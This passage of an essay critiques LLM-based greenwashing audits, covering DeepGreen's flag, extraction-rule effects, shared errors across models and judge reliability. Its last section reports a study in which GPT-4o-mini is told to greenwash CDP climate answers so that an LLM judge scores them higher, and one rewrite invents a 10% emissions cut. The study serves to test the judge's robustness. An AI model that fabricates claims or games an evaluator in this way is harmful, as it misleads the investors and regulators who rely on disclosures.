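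flag = 1 if GI is above the industry average and the environmental rating is below it; otherwise 0

The rating is the environmental part of a score from Huazheng, a Chinese firm that rates companies on ESG. The flag is meant to catch companies that sound concrete but perform badly. If the industry averaged a GI of 0.50 and Corvane had a poor rating, Corvane would be flagged. A rival with the same rating that wrote only slogans would have a GI of 0 and could never be flagged, and neither could a company that wrote nothing about the environment. DeepGreen's flag therefore measures something close to the opposite of the Cheap Talk Index, with a rating added. DeepGreen flagged 23% of company-years (a company-year is one company in one year).

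### What the students checked

Several students with financial backgrounds supplied the ground truth. For the first stage, they labelled ten random samples of 100 words, and Xu and colleagues compared the output of four models with the students' labels. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-plus were nearly tied. Kimi-K2 was 5% to 10% lower on accuracy and F1, and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, had an accuracy 10% to 20% below the others.

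Xu and colleagues broke the tie in favour of DeepSeek because the confidence scores it gave with its answers were more tightly clustered. This is a weak reason, since a model can give wrong answers with high confidence. In their second-stage test, giving the model longer passages made its high-confidence answers markedly worse and left the low-confidence ones about the same.

That test used 500 pairs of a word and its context, again labeled by hand. Xu and colleagues compared the plain model with one given more of the surrounding text and one that could retrieve material from the internet. The extra text made almost no difference. Retrieval improved every measure and brought the F1 score to 90%. They did not try the two together because of the cost, and they kept the whole experiment under $300.

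They interpret the improvement as a reduction in hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. But they measured how often the model matched the students' labels, and a model can mislabel a sentence without inventing anything. The result does show that retrieval helped with this task, whatever the reason.

Xu and colleagues also take the 90% to mean very few mistakes. But if 80% of the pairs were substantive, a program that always answered "substantive" would have an F1 of 89%. Xu and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which such a program would score zero. Retrieval also improved the results on this measure.

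The second stage therefore seems to sort sentences roughly as these students would. Xu and colleagues do not report inter-annotator agreement, and nobody checked the final flag against companies known to have misled the public.

### A gap of six points

For the penalty test, a company counts as penalised in a given year if it or a subsidiary received any penalty from an environmental authority. Companies were penalised in 51.7% of company-years. The published estimates imply a rate of 57% for flagged company-years and 50% for the rest. After adjustment for industry, year and seven company traits, such as debt, profit and years since listing, the gap was 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6 and a plausible range of about 3 to 9 points.

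The 6.3 points mean that among sixteen flagged companies, about one more had a penalty than among sixteen similar companies without a flag. Xu and colleagues instead interpret them as one in sixteen penalised companies having engaged in greenwashing, but by their own figures, about a quarter of the penalised company-years had a flag.

The DeepGreen paper also calls the flag a "lead indicator" of violations, but its main test compares the flag with penalties from the same year. Companies publish annual reports after the year ends, when they have already received those penalties. For example, a system that reads the 2022 report can't give early warning of a fine from June 2022.

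The penalty data are puzzling too. IPE, a Chinese environmental group, worked with a business newspaper on the *A-share Listed Companies Environmental Risk Report (2020-2021)* (2021), which counted over 2,000 penalties in a year at 705 of more than 4,000 listed companies. That is less than 18% of companies, with an average of about three penalties each. In DeepGreen's data, more than half of the companies have a penalty in a typical year, but none has more than two.

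Differences in coverage may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. IPE (2022) counted 272 companies that were at fault, or had subsidiaries at fault, in the first quarter of 2022. If a different 272 companies had been at fault every quarter, the year's total would be 1,088, which is only 35% of DeepGreen's 3,123 companies even if all 1,088 were in its sample. IPE may have missed many penalties, but the gap is large enough that somebody should compare the two lists before relying on the result.

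### Why polluters might get flagged anyway

The flag also depends partly on the penalties. *Government Environmental Regulation and Corporate ESG Performance* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) lists environmental violations among the indicators that Huazheng uses for its environmental score. A fine can therefore lower a company's rating, which makes a flag more likely, and this may account for some of the association between flags and penalties.

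The other half of the flag has a similar problem. Rules from 2021 require every listed company to disclose its environmental penalties in its annual report (Conventus Law, 2021). Companies that the authorities designate as "key polluting entities" must also describe their discharges and pollution-control facilities. DeepGreen would probably count many of those descriptions as substantive. Heavy polluters would then have a high GI because the law requires these details, and more fines because more can go wrong in their operations.

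Fines can also lead to more disclosure. Under separate rules in force since February 2022, certain penalties oblige a listed company to publish environmental information the following year, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A company that has to report a fine has good reason to also describe what it did to fix the problem, which would raise its GI.

### What the extra tests rule out

Xu and colleagues ran three further tests to support their causal claim. The first uses an instrumental variable, which influences the suspected cause but has no other connection to the outcome. For example, if a lottery had made some companies write more concretely, a researcher could use it to separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the pollution.

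Xu and colleagues use a company's flag from the year before as their instrument. It predicts the current flag very well. Of the companies with a flag one year, 82% had one the next, compared with 3% of the others. But flags persist because companies change slowly. If Corvane has a flag both years because it runs old, dirty kilns, the kilns also connect last year's flag to this year's fines. Xu and colleagues argue that rhetoric persists while regulators respond to current events, but this doesn't remove the connection.

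The test is still useful because it uses the order of events. Controlling for last year's penalties reduces the estimated effect of the flag from 8.3 points to 5.1. Because last year's flag predicts this year's imperfectly, this implies that a company flagged last year was roughly 4 points more likely to have a penalty this year, which is the closest the study comes to a result about later penalties. In the same calculation, a penalty last year raised the chance of another this year by about 42 points.

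The second test, propensity score matching, is meant to check whether the gap arises simply because flagged companies are larger, more indebted or more profitable. It pairs each flagged company-year with an unflagged one that is similar on such traits. The gap remains, at roughly 8 points. But the matching includes no measure of emissions, so two cement makers can be closely matched even if one has twice as many kilns for inspectors to visit.

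The placebo test replaces the flag with random numbers. As expected, these had almost no relation to penalties, and the real flag's relation to penalties was far outside the range they produced. This rules out a fluke or a fault in the statistical model, but not the possibility that pollution causes both the flag and the penalties, because the random numbers have no connection to pollution either.

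Xu and colleagues don't report the simple test of entering GI and the rating separately, so the language model may contribute nothing. Suppose that, regardless of how they write, the half of companies with below-average ratings get penalties in 57% of years and the other half in 46%. DeepGreen flags the 23% of companies that have low ratings and concrete prose, so flagged companies would have a penalty rate of 57%. Unflagged companies would have a rate of 50%, because they include the remaining low-rated companies and all the high-rated ones. Both rates match those in the study.

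### Company traits that weaken the link

Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for different kinds of company. An odds ratio of 1.35 means a flag raises a 50% chance of a penalty to about 57%, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference. I have left out medium-sized companies, whose results resemble those of small ones.

| Companies | Company-years | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
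| No foreign investment or ownership | 8,814 | 1.35 | 1.18 to 1.54 |
| Foreign investment or ownership | 543 | 0.65 | 0.37 to 1.15 |
| No energy-saving activities | 7,160 | 1.37 | 1.19 to 1.58 |
| Energy-saving activities | 2,205 | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.63 |
| No environmental certificate | 7,790 | 1.36 | 1.18 to 1.55 |
| Environmental certificate | 1,576 | 1.26 | 0.87 to 1.81 |
| Weak governance | 4,028 | 1.34 | 1.12 to 1.60 |
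| Strong governance | 5,340 | 1.30 | 1.10 to 1.54 |
| Small | 6,312 | 1.44 | 1.24 to 1.67 |
| Large | 374 | 0.54 | 0.18 to 1.64 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that foreign ownership, energy saving, certificates and large size all weaken the link, because it is not statistically significant among companies with these traits. They suggest that such companies use their green credentials as a shield. But these groups are also much smaller, which makes any link harder to detect. The odds ratio is 1.26 for certified companies and 1.36 for uncertified ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference for energy saving could too, and the estimate for large companies is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. Only the difference for foreign ownership is hard to explain by chance, and it is based on 543 company-years.

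Xu and colleagues also report that green investors weaken the link between being flagged and being penalized, and here the difference is statistically significant. They attribute this to investors watching the company and helping it improve. In their estimates, though, flagged companies have the same odds of a penalty with or without green investors. The gap between flagged and unflagged companies closes because unflagged companies with green investors have more penalties than other unflagged companies. Green investors may prefer industries that regulators watch closely, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but the estimates don't show that these investors protect flagged companies from penalties.

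### A fine is not a finding of deception

Environmental authorities mostly punish companies for what they do to the environment. IPE's *Green Finance/Risk Weekly Of National Business Daily* includes a fine of 118,000 yuan for starting construction without approval, and IPE also lists one of 520,200 yuan for occupying forest land. Neither involves a misleading statement. A company can break a rule and report the fine accurately, without misleading anyone. DeepGreen's yes-or-no label also treats small and large fines alike, whereas *Air Pollution, Environmental Violation Risk, and the Cost of Debt* scores violations by severity, using local governments' own scales.

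Chinese law offers a closer proxy label. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's 2021 rules on environmental disclosure (*企业环境信息依法披露管理办法*) forbid false records, misleading statements and major omissions. A penalty for violating this ban would concern what the company told the public. Such cases may be rare, but even a few dozen would test DeepGreen more directly than thousands of construction and forestry fines.

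Enforcement is also uneven. Yan and colleagues studied a programme that audited how local officials managed natural resources. The audits gave officials a reason to press companies harder. ESG scores fell at private companies but not significantly at state-owned ones, and they fell most in central China. This evidence is indirect because the study measured ratings, not fines, but it suggests that the pressure on a company depends partly on who owns it and where it is. Political connections may matter too. A tool judged by how well it predicts fines could therefore score well by learning which companies inspectors visit.

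At most, DeepGreen's result supports using the flag to help rank companies for closer inspection. A ranking can be useful even when many flags are wrong, if inspectors find more violations near the top of the list than they would by chance. DeepGreen's advantage is small. About 57 of every 100 flagged companies would have a penalty, compared with 52 of every 100 chosen at random. Last year's penalties would predict this year's much better, so a regulator would first want to know whether the flag adds anything to a list of past offenders.

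Nobody appears to have published a replication or a version that uses a late-2026 frontier model. A stronger model might sort the sentences better, but the flag would still depend on the same rating, and the penalties would still be for pollution and missing permits.

To prove that Corvane deceived anyone, a regulator would need a particular statement and evidence of the facts behind it. DeepGreen's flag applies to a whole company for a whole year, so it doesn't identify which statement to check. A fine for dust at one of Corvane's quarries would make the flag look right without showing that the claimed 25% emissions cut was false. If Corvane had achieved the cut by selling kilns, it might never be fined.

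## How model and extraction choices change what an audit finds

Xu and colleagues chose one model, one part of each annual report and one set of labels to build DeepGreen's flag. Every automated audit involves choices like these, and they can change which companies it flags, regardless of whether those companies were honest. Gun (2026) measured this effect in *From Prompt to Variable* by having four LLMs read US 10-K filings, then processing the same stored answers under different rules. With one model's answers, the narrowest rules flagged 33.7% of filings and the broadest flagged 89.4%.

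The study is about economic shocks, not greenwashing. Gun wanted to find companies that reported being affected by an event that hit the whole economy or their sector, such as the 2008 financial crisis or Brexit. The sample has 15,600 filings from 2000 to 2025. Gun used mid-sized open models from 2026: two versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and Nemotron 3 Super. For each section of a filing, a model listed the risk factors, the current or past shocks and the expected future shocks, with a quotation for every entry. Ordinary software then checked that the quotations appeared in the filing.

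### One failed quotation can erase an answer

An acceptance rule determines what happens when part of a response fails its checks. A model listed 32 risk factors and one current or past shock from the "Risk Factors" section of a filing by the chipmaker Skyworks Solutions. Four of the risk-factor quotations failed because the text was split across bullet points. The shock passed, but it was lost too because the pipeline used joint acceptance, which rejects the whole response if any part fails. Separate acceptance accepts or rejects each of the response's three lists independently.

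Under joint acceptance, each model lost less than 12% of the 12,398 available Risk Factors sections. But the models failed on different filings, so only 77.6% of the sections had an accepted answer from all four. Separate acceptance raised this to 98.6%. The missing sections were mostly long and old. Among sections with real content, joint acceptance kept 48% of those from 2000 and 85% of those from 2025. A researcher who used joint acceptance to study trends would partly be measuring changes in what the software accepted.

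The damage also depends on how the researcher treats the rejected answers. Suppose a tool reads 100 sustainability reports, accepts its answers for 80 and flags 48 of those. Leaving out the other 20 gives a flag rate of 60%, and counting them as clean gives 48%. If the tool had accepted every answer, the rate could have been anywhere from 48% (none of the 20 flagged) to 68% (all of them flagged). In Gun's data, this range was 25 percentage points wide under joint acceptance and 1.6 under separate acceptance.

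### Where the tool looks and what it counts

A section rule determines which parts of a filing the tool uses, and a label rule determines which kinds of entry count. Gun's models could label a shock as one of 42 named events or use a catch-all for other economic events. In the Risk Factors of Unified Western Grocers, one model found only a catch-all shock. In another section, management's discussion of the year's results, the company reported a $1.3 million expense related to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 financial reporting law and one of the 42 named events. If only named events count, the tool flags the company only when it also uses management's discussion. If the catch-all counts too, the Risk Factors alone are enough for a flag.

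These are the results for the smaller Gemma model on the 8,987 filings for which all four models had complete answers:

| Sections used | Labels counted | Filings flagged | Difference in financial distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Factors | Named events | 33.7% | −3.0 points |
| Three sections | Named events | 45.6% | −2.1 points |
| Risk Factors | Named and catch-all | 69.0% | 0.0 points |
| Three sections | Named and catch-all | 89.4% | +5.3 points |

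The last column compares flagged filings with the rest, adjusting for industry, year and the length of the Risk Factors. A filing counted as distressed if at least two of the four models found signs of trouble with lenders, such as a default notice. Companies that reported shocks looked less distressed than others under the narrowest rules and more distressed under the broadest. This reversal occurred with all four models, but the change was statistically significant only for the two Gemma models.

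The catch-all label explains much of the reversal. Under the broadest rules, 10.3% of unflagged filings showed distress, compared with 13.7% of those with a named event and 17.6% of those with only a catch-all shock. Some catch-all entries described the company's own losses or bankruptcy rather than anything that had happened to the economy, so a company could get a shock flag because it was in distress. When Gun removed entries that mentioned terms such as "bankruptcy", left out filings with almost no Risk Factors text and adjusted for the length of all three sections, the change in the estimate was no longer statistically detectable.

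Similar totals can also come from different companies. For the larger Gemma model, reading the two extra sections added nearly the same number of filings under either label rule, but only a third of the filings added under at least one rule were added under both.

Many of the underlying entries were doubtful too. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, checked 700 of them without being told which rule had produced each one. To be fully valid, an entry needed a quotation that supported the event, an event that affected the economy or a sector, the right label, and an effect that had already happened. Depending on the judge and the group of entries, 25% to 44% passed. When possible effects such as "could reduce sales" also counted, about 60% to 65% passed.

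Nobody validated these judges against people, and LLM judges can have biases. Both rejected all 90 entries in which Gun had planted a defect, so they can catch obvious mistakes. They were less consistent on ordinary entries. Of 60 that Claude had accepted twice before, Claude accepted 57 on a new reading and GPT accepted 42. The 25% to 44% range is good evidence that many entries were weak, but it is not a reliable error rate.

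### What carries over to greenwashing

Gun's percentages apply to one pipeline and one subject, so they don't show how much a greenwashing audit would change. But the three rules work the same way for any subject. Suppose a tool checks its quotations against Corvane's report, and one fails to match because a page number interrupts the sentence. If the tool then drops the whole report and records no misleading claims, Corvane will appear to have made none because of the report's page layout.

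The section rule may matter even more for greenwashing, because the evidence against a claim is often far from the claim. A tool that reads only Corvane's climate chapter could find its claims and miss the kiln table and the investment plan that contradict them. (A company that knew which chapters the tool read could also choose where to put its awkward facts.)

A label such as "other green claim" could cause the same problem as Gun's catch-all label. It might include ordinary statements about regulation and fines, and an auditor would then find that companies with many green claims also had many fines. Greenwashing labels are probably less reliable than Gun's. People can usually agree on whether a passage is about Brexit, but the labellers for ClimateBERT's specificity classifier barely agreed on what was specific. However, the European reporting standards prescribe what a company must disclose,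 which should make the right passages easier to find.

### More text can make the answer worse

Giving a model the whole report doesn't always make its audit more accurate. *SARA* (2026) describes a tool that finds the passages in a sustainability report that answer each legal requirement. The paper compares three ways of giving passages to GPT-5.4, using 874 requirements that experts had annotated in two reports. Supplying only passages on the relevant topic was cheaper, faster and more accurate than supplying the full report. The test was small, covering only two reports, and the model still wouldn't see any passage that the filter had put under the wrong topic.

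Schmoll and Jatowt (2025) found something similar in *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports*, which studied the EU Taxonomy, the EU's official list of activities that can count as environmentally sustainable. They collected 2023 reports from 190 companies, mostly German and Austrian, removed the section in which each company listed its Taxonomy activities, and asked five models to infer the activities. They also tested three of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the rest of the report. Those three averaged an F1 score of 0.27 when given only the company's name and 0.23 when given the report.

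The study's best-performing system listed candidate activities from the report and then checked them against a summary. On 50 companies it reached an F1 of 0.33. About two in three of the activities it suggested were wrong, and it missed about 60% of the right ones.

Schmoll and Jatowt also asked two Gemini models what share of each company's turnover and spending came from activities on the list. For turnover, the answers were off by 30 percentage points on average, and guessing the average share for every company would have been more accurate. The models had to predict these figures rather than extract them, because the section containing them was missing. The result therefore shows that the models couldn't work out these figures from a company's prose, but it is little evidence of whether they could copy a figure from a table. The models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated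 the test with stronger ones.

### Right numbers, wrong meaning

Current models copy figures well but sometimes attach them to the wrong thing. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, asked three models 540 questions about US company filings. One question was how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which a filing lists as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

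The digits and arithmetic matched the source in about 99% of the figures that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reported. But about 6% of Claude's figures and 5% of GPT's either had the right digits while referring to the wrong company, period, unit or concept, or came from correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The share was 15% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On questions about groups of affiliated investors, fewer than half of each model's figures referred to the right thing, though there were only nine groups. The models could use only passages found by a simple keyword search, so some of these errors may come from missing evidence.

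An emissions audit has the same problem. A model might quote Corvane's 6.8 million tonnes accurately but treat it as the whole company's emissions, when the figure covers only the kilns. Checking that "6.8" appears in the report would not catch this error.

### Quotations that are not exact

Quotations let a reader check a model's answer, but they may not contain the company's exact words. Models drop words and tidy formatting, and the software that processes their answers may change the text again. Gun's pipeline shortened long quotations. If the result still didn't match the filing, the software kept the longest matching clause of at least eight words. If there was none, it substituted the most similar passage, provided it was similar enough.

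In a companion audit that Gun reports, this processing changed 22.0% of one model's sampled quotations and 59.5% of another's. Most of the changes only shortened or reformatted the text. The software substituted a different passage for just 2.2% and 4.1%, respectively. But passages with similar wording can have opposite meanings, as in "We do not expect to build new coal-fired kilns before 2035" and "We expect to build new coal-fired kilns before 2035".

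Gun and a co-author also tested a more cautious version of the software, which blocks some changes of this kind. Two people compared 100 of its substitutions with the models' original quotations. They agreed that 74 kept the meaning, 7 changed it and 2 were unclear, and they disagreed on the other 17.

When a quotation fails to match its source, the model usually hasn't invented it. In another test of ten models, only 50.6% of quotations matched the source exactly, but 95.6% matched once Gun ignored differences in spacing, typography and capital letters. Results can be worse with other tools. For *EVis+* (2026), a tool for exploring geoscience literature, researchers checked 1,338 quoted passages, ignoring the same differences. Only 24.1% were word for word, 26.8% were paraphrases, and 7.3% had no adequate match in the literature. An auditor who plans to accuse Corvane of something should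 copy the sentence directly from the report.

### Seven models read the same calls

Changing the model can change the result even when the text and instructions stay the same. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven inexpensive models from 2025 score 1,946 transcripts on 13 qualities, using the same instructions. The transcripts were of calls in which large US companies answered analysts' questions. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for how positive the answers sounded, but much lower for most other qualities.

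The lowest correlation, 0.23, was for a measure of specificity that should have been the easiest to agree on. The models had to count specific items, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words. The typical count of items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models also miscounted words, with totals from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. If an answer has 3,900 words and 39 specific items, the right ratio is 1%, but a model that counts only 390 words will report 10%. Auditors should use ordinary software to count words, since using the true word counts raised the correlation to 0.47.

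Boustanifar and Mansouri then tested whether each model's climate-risk score was related to how the company's share price moved around the call. The estimates ranged from −0.4 to +0.2, and only the one based on Qwen's scores was statistically significant. The different signs may be due to chance, since the other six estimates weren't statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, a researcher who used only Qwen would have reported a finding that the other models didn't support.

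Two models agreed no more often when both were confident, so the models' own confidence did not help identify the better scores. Averaging all seven models gave reliable rankings for ten of the 13 measures, but reliable score levels for only five. Unreliable levels are a problem for any audit with a fixed cut-off, such as "flag every company above 0.7". Newer frontier models disagreed less, but still substantially.

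### Photographs and charts

Sustainability reports can also mislead through pictures, such as a forest on the cover of a cement maker's report. *Evaluating Multimodal AI for Greenwashing Detection* (2025) compared ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 Polish reports. Each chatbot scored every report from 0 to 10 for greenwashing, overall and for environmental, social and governance matters. Agreement between the chatbots, measured by alpha, was about 0, whereas the researchers had expected 0.65 to 0.75.

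The researchers also expected companies with poor ESG performance to get higher greenwashing scores, but high performers often did, and they concluded that the chatbots confuse polished communication with deception. That is plausible, but they compared the scores with a national ranking of ESG performance. A poor performer that reports honestly should get a low greenwashing score, so the study can't be used to calculate an error rate. The chatbots' lack of agreement is stronger evidence of unreliability because it doesn't depend on the ranking. If three chatbots give unrelated scores to the same reports, at most one of them can be reliable.

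Current models are much better, but they are still weak at reading pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The test was built from 136 questions, which people working without tools got right 91% of the time, typically in about a minute. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the full set correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got it and its close variants right on every try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

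The questions were chosen from ones that some model had already got wrong, so they don't show how often a model would misread a company's charts, but they are still a reason to check charts separately. Suppose Corvane draws its kiln emissions as two bars, 8.0 and 6.8 million tonnes, on an axis that starts at 6. The second bar is 60% shorter than the first, although emissions fell by 15%. An auditor could ask a model about this chart several times in different words and compare the answers with the table. Several correct answers would be stronger evidence than one that the model can read the chart reliably.

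### When every model agrees and is wrong

Some auditors run several models, accept the answers they share and send only the disagreements to a person. This works well if the models make unrelated mistakes. But each model's answer can contain an error that all of them share as well as an error of its own:

answer = truth + shared error + own error

Subtracting one model's answer from another's cancels both the truth and any error the models share, so the difference shows only the errors they don't share. Suppose four models read only the front of Corvane's report and answer that emissions fell by 25%, 25%, 26% and 25%. Their answers agree closely, but a table that none of them saw gives 15%.

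Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured this on the same 15,600 filings. The four models looked for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a rule that debt may not exceed four times earnings. Every model read the same passages, which were selected by keyword rules and typically made up about 12% of a document. All four gave the same answer on about 89% of filings.

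Two stronger LLMs, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read a sample of the filings in full. Among filings where all four models had found no limit, about 5% contained one (plausible range 2.5% to 9.2%). Under a narrower definition of a limit, it was about 1%. Gun traced 16 of the misses, all to rules that the models shared. In five, the passage was outside the selected text. In eight, the prompt didn't cover that kind of clause. In two, the limit was a formula, which the software didn't count as a number. In the last, all four models found the limit, but the sentence ran across a page break and the software rejected their quotations.

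The choice of documents had a similar effect. When Gun also counted loan agreements attached to the filings, the share of filings each model flagged rose by about three percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The measured increase in these limits since the early 2000s shrank from about 13 points to under 8. The models agreed on the trend with or without the attachments, so their agreement could not be used to tell which version was right.

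Models can also share mistakes that don't come from the pipeline. Gun asked twelve other models a related question about 500 documents and compared their answers with the Anthropic model's. If two models each make unrelated mistakes on 10% of documents, both will be wrong on about 1%. In Gun's test, a typical pair of models both differed from the Anthropic model 5.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. Some of this overlap may be because certain documents are hard or because the Anthropic model made mistakes too. When all twelve agreed on an answer and the Anthropic model differed, Gun usually found the twelve were right. But all twelve also missed two genuine loan conditions.

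A majority vote can't fix an error that most of the models share, and neither can a stronger model if it gets the same incomplete text. Gun recommends having someone read a random sample of the filings on which all the models agree. In a greenwashing audit, that sample should include reports that every model cleared, and the reader should have the whole report, not just the passages the software selected.

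## One language model judges disclosures rewritten by another

Companies that expect a language model to read their disclosures can use one to write them. *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score companies' answers about their emission targets. The same model then "greenwashed" 100 answers from companies outside the leading group and scored the new versions. By the paper's own figures, rewriting removed between a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the score gap between the leading companies and the rest, although the paper concludes that the judge is "quite robust".

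### Two ways to score an answer

The answers come from CDP's 2022 climate questionnaire, which companies fill in voluntarily. One question covers targets for total emissions and progress towards them, and another covers the same for emissions relative to the company's size. Of the 1,416 European companies that answered at least one of these questions, 147 were on CDP's A List of companies it considers leaders. Chuang and colleagues used the list as their proxy for a good answer.

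Their first scoring method is a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers prompt the model to consider accuracy, specificity, completeness and clarity, to ignore length and irrelevant material, and not to fall for greenwashing tactics. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers could average the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking only the likeliest. If the model gives "3" a probability of 70% and "4" a probability of 30%, the score is 3.3. Nearly all the probability usually fell on one number, so most scores were close to whole numbers, and they clustered at 3 and 4.

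The second method is pairwise comparison, in which the model reads two answers and picks the better one. The model compares each answer with 24 others drawn at random, and the answer's score is the percentage of comparisons it is expected to win. If Corvane's answer won 18 of its 24 comparisons, it would score 75. This takes 24 times as many queries as a rating, so Chuang and colleagues applied it only to the 147 leaders and 147 randomly chosen other companies.

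LLM judges have known biases and may favour the answer that comes first, the longer answer, or text from their own family of models. An auditor can check for order bias by asking every question again with the answers in reverse order, though Chuang and colleagues don't report doing so.

Small changes to the prompt affected the results. Showing the model one example of an answer that deserved a 5 made its ratings separate the leaders better, but a second example added little. A description of what each number meant didn't help overall. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict helped slightly with comparisons but made ratings worse.

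### How far ahead the leaders were

To measure the separation, Chuang and colleagues used the earth mover's distance. Picture each group's scores as a pile of earth along the scale. The distance is the least average movement that would turn one pile into the other. For two groups of equal size *n*, sort each from lowest to highest, match them in order and calculate

distance = (1/n) × Σ |leader's score − other's score| / length of the scale

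Suppose four leaders score 3, 4, 4 and 5, and four other companies score 2, 2, 3 and 4. Pairing the scores in order gives gaps of 1, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.25 points. The scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points long, so the distance is 1.25/4, or 0.31. Groups with identical scores have a distance of 0.

They also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of leaders who pass and the share of others who pass.

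| Scoring method | Earth mover's distance | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, no example | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Rating, one example | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Rating, two examples | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise comparison with explanation | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparisons separate the groups better than ratings do. They do so by a wide margin on the earth mover's distance, but much of that margin comes from how widely the scores are spread. Win rates cover the whole scale, while ratings bunch in the middle, and spreading scores out increases the earth mover's distance even if the order of the companies stays the same. The two methods are about equal on the KS statistic, which depends only on order.

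A KS statistic of 0.44 is a real but modest signal. It could come from, for example, a cut-off that 72% of leaders and 28% of the other companies pass. Applied to all 1,416 companies, that cut-off would select about 106 leaders and 355 others, so fewer than one in four selected companies would be on the A List.

The judge may be better than this suggests, because CDP also bases the list on dozens of other questions. A company could answer these two very well and still miss the list because of its answers on governance. But CDP may not have checked the companies' claims either, so even perfect agreement with the A List wouldn't show that the leaders cut their emissions more.

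### Three versions of one answer

For the gaming test, Chuang and colleagues randomly chose 100 companies that were not on the A List. They told GPT-4o-mini that the company wanted to be on the list and asked for more specificity, clarity, completeness and depth, with tangible actions and measurable progress. They then explicitly told the model to greenwash the answer with terms that made the company seem greener.

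The model did this under three conditions. In the first, it had no restrictions. In the second, which the researchers call "fixed accuracy", it was told not to present plans as completed actions or targets as results. The third and strictest condition also told it to keep the original word count.

Chuang and colleagues print one company's answer with all its rewrites. The original is 22 words of poor English about a 25% cut in "refrigation gas consumption" that is meant to lower the company's Scope 2 emissions, those from the energy it buys. The strictest rewrite makes the same two points in 28 words of correct English. The fixed-accuracy version, at 66 words, adds that the company is "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies" and is dedicated to "environmental stewardship", neither of which is in the original. The version with no limits runs to more than 100 words and includes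 a claim the model made up, that "we have successfully reduced our refrigeration gas consumption by 10%". It also promises to meet the target by the end of "the specified timeline", although the original gives no timeline.

The rewrites may also have hidden a mistake. Leaks of refrigerant gas normally count as direct emissions (Scope 1), so the company may have confused its categories. The broken sentence in the original might have led a careful reader to question the Scope 2 claim, but all three rewrites repeat the claim in confident English.

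### Most of the lead disappears

These are the average scores of the 100 answers and their distance from the leaders' unedited answers:

| | Original | Accuracy and length fixed | Accuracy fixed | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 2.96 | 3.20 (+0.24) | 3.52 (+0.56) | 3.59 (+0.63) |
| Average pairwise score (0 to 100) | 48.2 | 50.8 (+2.6) | 58.7 (+10.5) | 61.8 (+13.6) |
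| Distance from leaders, ratings | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Distance from leaders, pairwise | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Share of distance lost, ratings | | 35% | 82% | 88% |
| Share of distance lost, pairwise | | 25% | 54% | 67% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the rounded distances. The published table heads the accuracy-fixed column "Fixed length", which is evidently a slip.)

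The case for calling the judge robust rests on the first two rows. With accuracy and length fixed, the gains look small, at 0.24 on a five-point scale and 2.6 on a hundred-point scale. Even with no limits, large gains were rare. Only 7% of answers gained at least 1.5 rating points or 40 pairwise points, and none went from a rating of 1 to a 4.

But few companies need a jump from 1 to 4. The leaders were ahead by only 0.17, which is 0.68 points on a scale 4 points long. A gain of 0.24 points closes about a third of that lead, and a gain of 0.56 closes most of it. With accuracy fixed, the remaining distance of 0.03 is about 0.12 of a rating point, so an investor could hardly use the ratings to choose between companies. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in score can make weak companies "seem similar to high-performing ones", but they keep the word "robust" in their conclusion.

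The word is fair only when the rewriting does no more than polish the English and the judge compares answers in pairs. The leaders then keep three-quarters of their lead. Pairwise comparison also preserved more of the lead than ratings did under the looser limits. Bunched ratings can't fully explain this, because stretching the scale evenly wouldn't change the share of the lead that is lost. The size of the lead before rewriting is uncertain, however, and depends a good deal on the sample. It was 0.24 for these 100 companies and 0.31 for the 147 in the earlier test.

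Rewriting helped weak answers most, with the largest gains, around two points, among those that originally scored between 1 and 2. Most rewritten answers scored no higher than about 4, whatever their original score. This is a problem for an auditor because the tool is supposed to find the companies with the worst answers.

Nobody rewrote the leaders' answers in the experiment. If leaders used the same tool, they would probably gain less, because they start closer to the maximum score. The gap would be wider than in the experiment but narrower than before any rewriting. An auditor would see everyone's scores rise on the rating scale, but not in pairwise scores, where one company's win is another's loss and the average stays at 50.

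### Polish, padding and invention

The judge is sometimes right to give a rewritten disclosure a higher score. Some of the 100 companies probably lost points at first for their English. Chuang and colleagues note that corrections to grammar and wording were especially common for companies from outside English-speaking countries. The judge had instructions to reward clarity, so if the refrigeration company's answer gains half a point because it is now readable, the higher score is consistent with those instructions, and the original score was arguably unfair.

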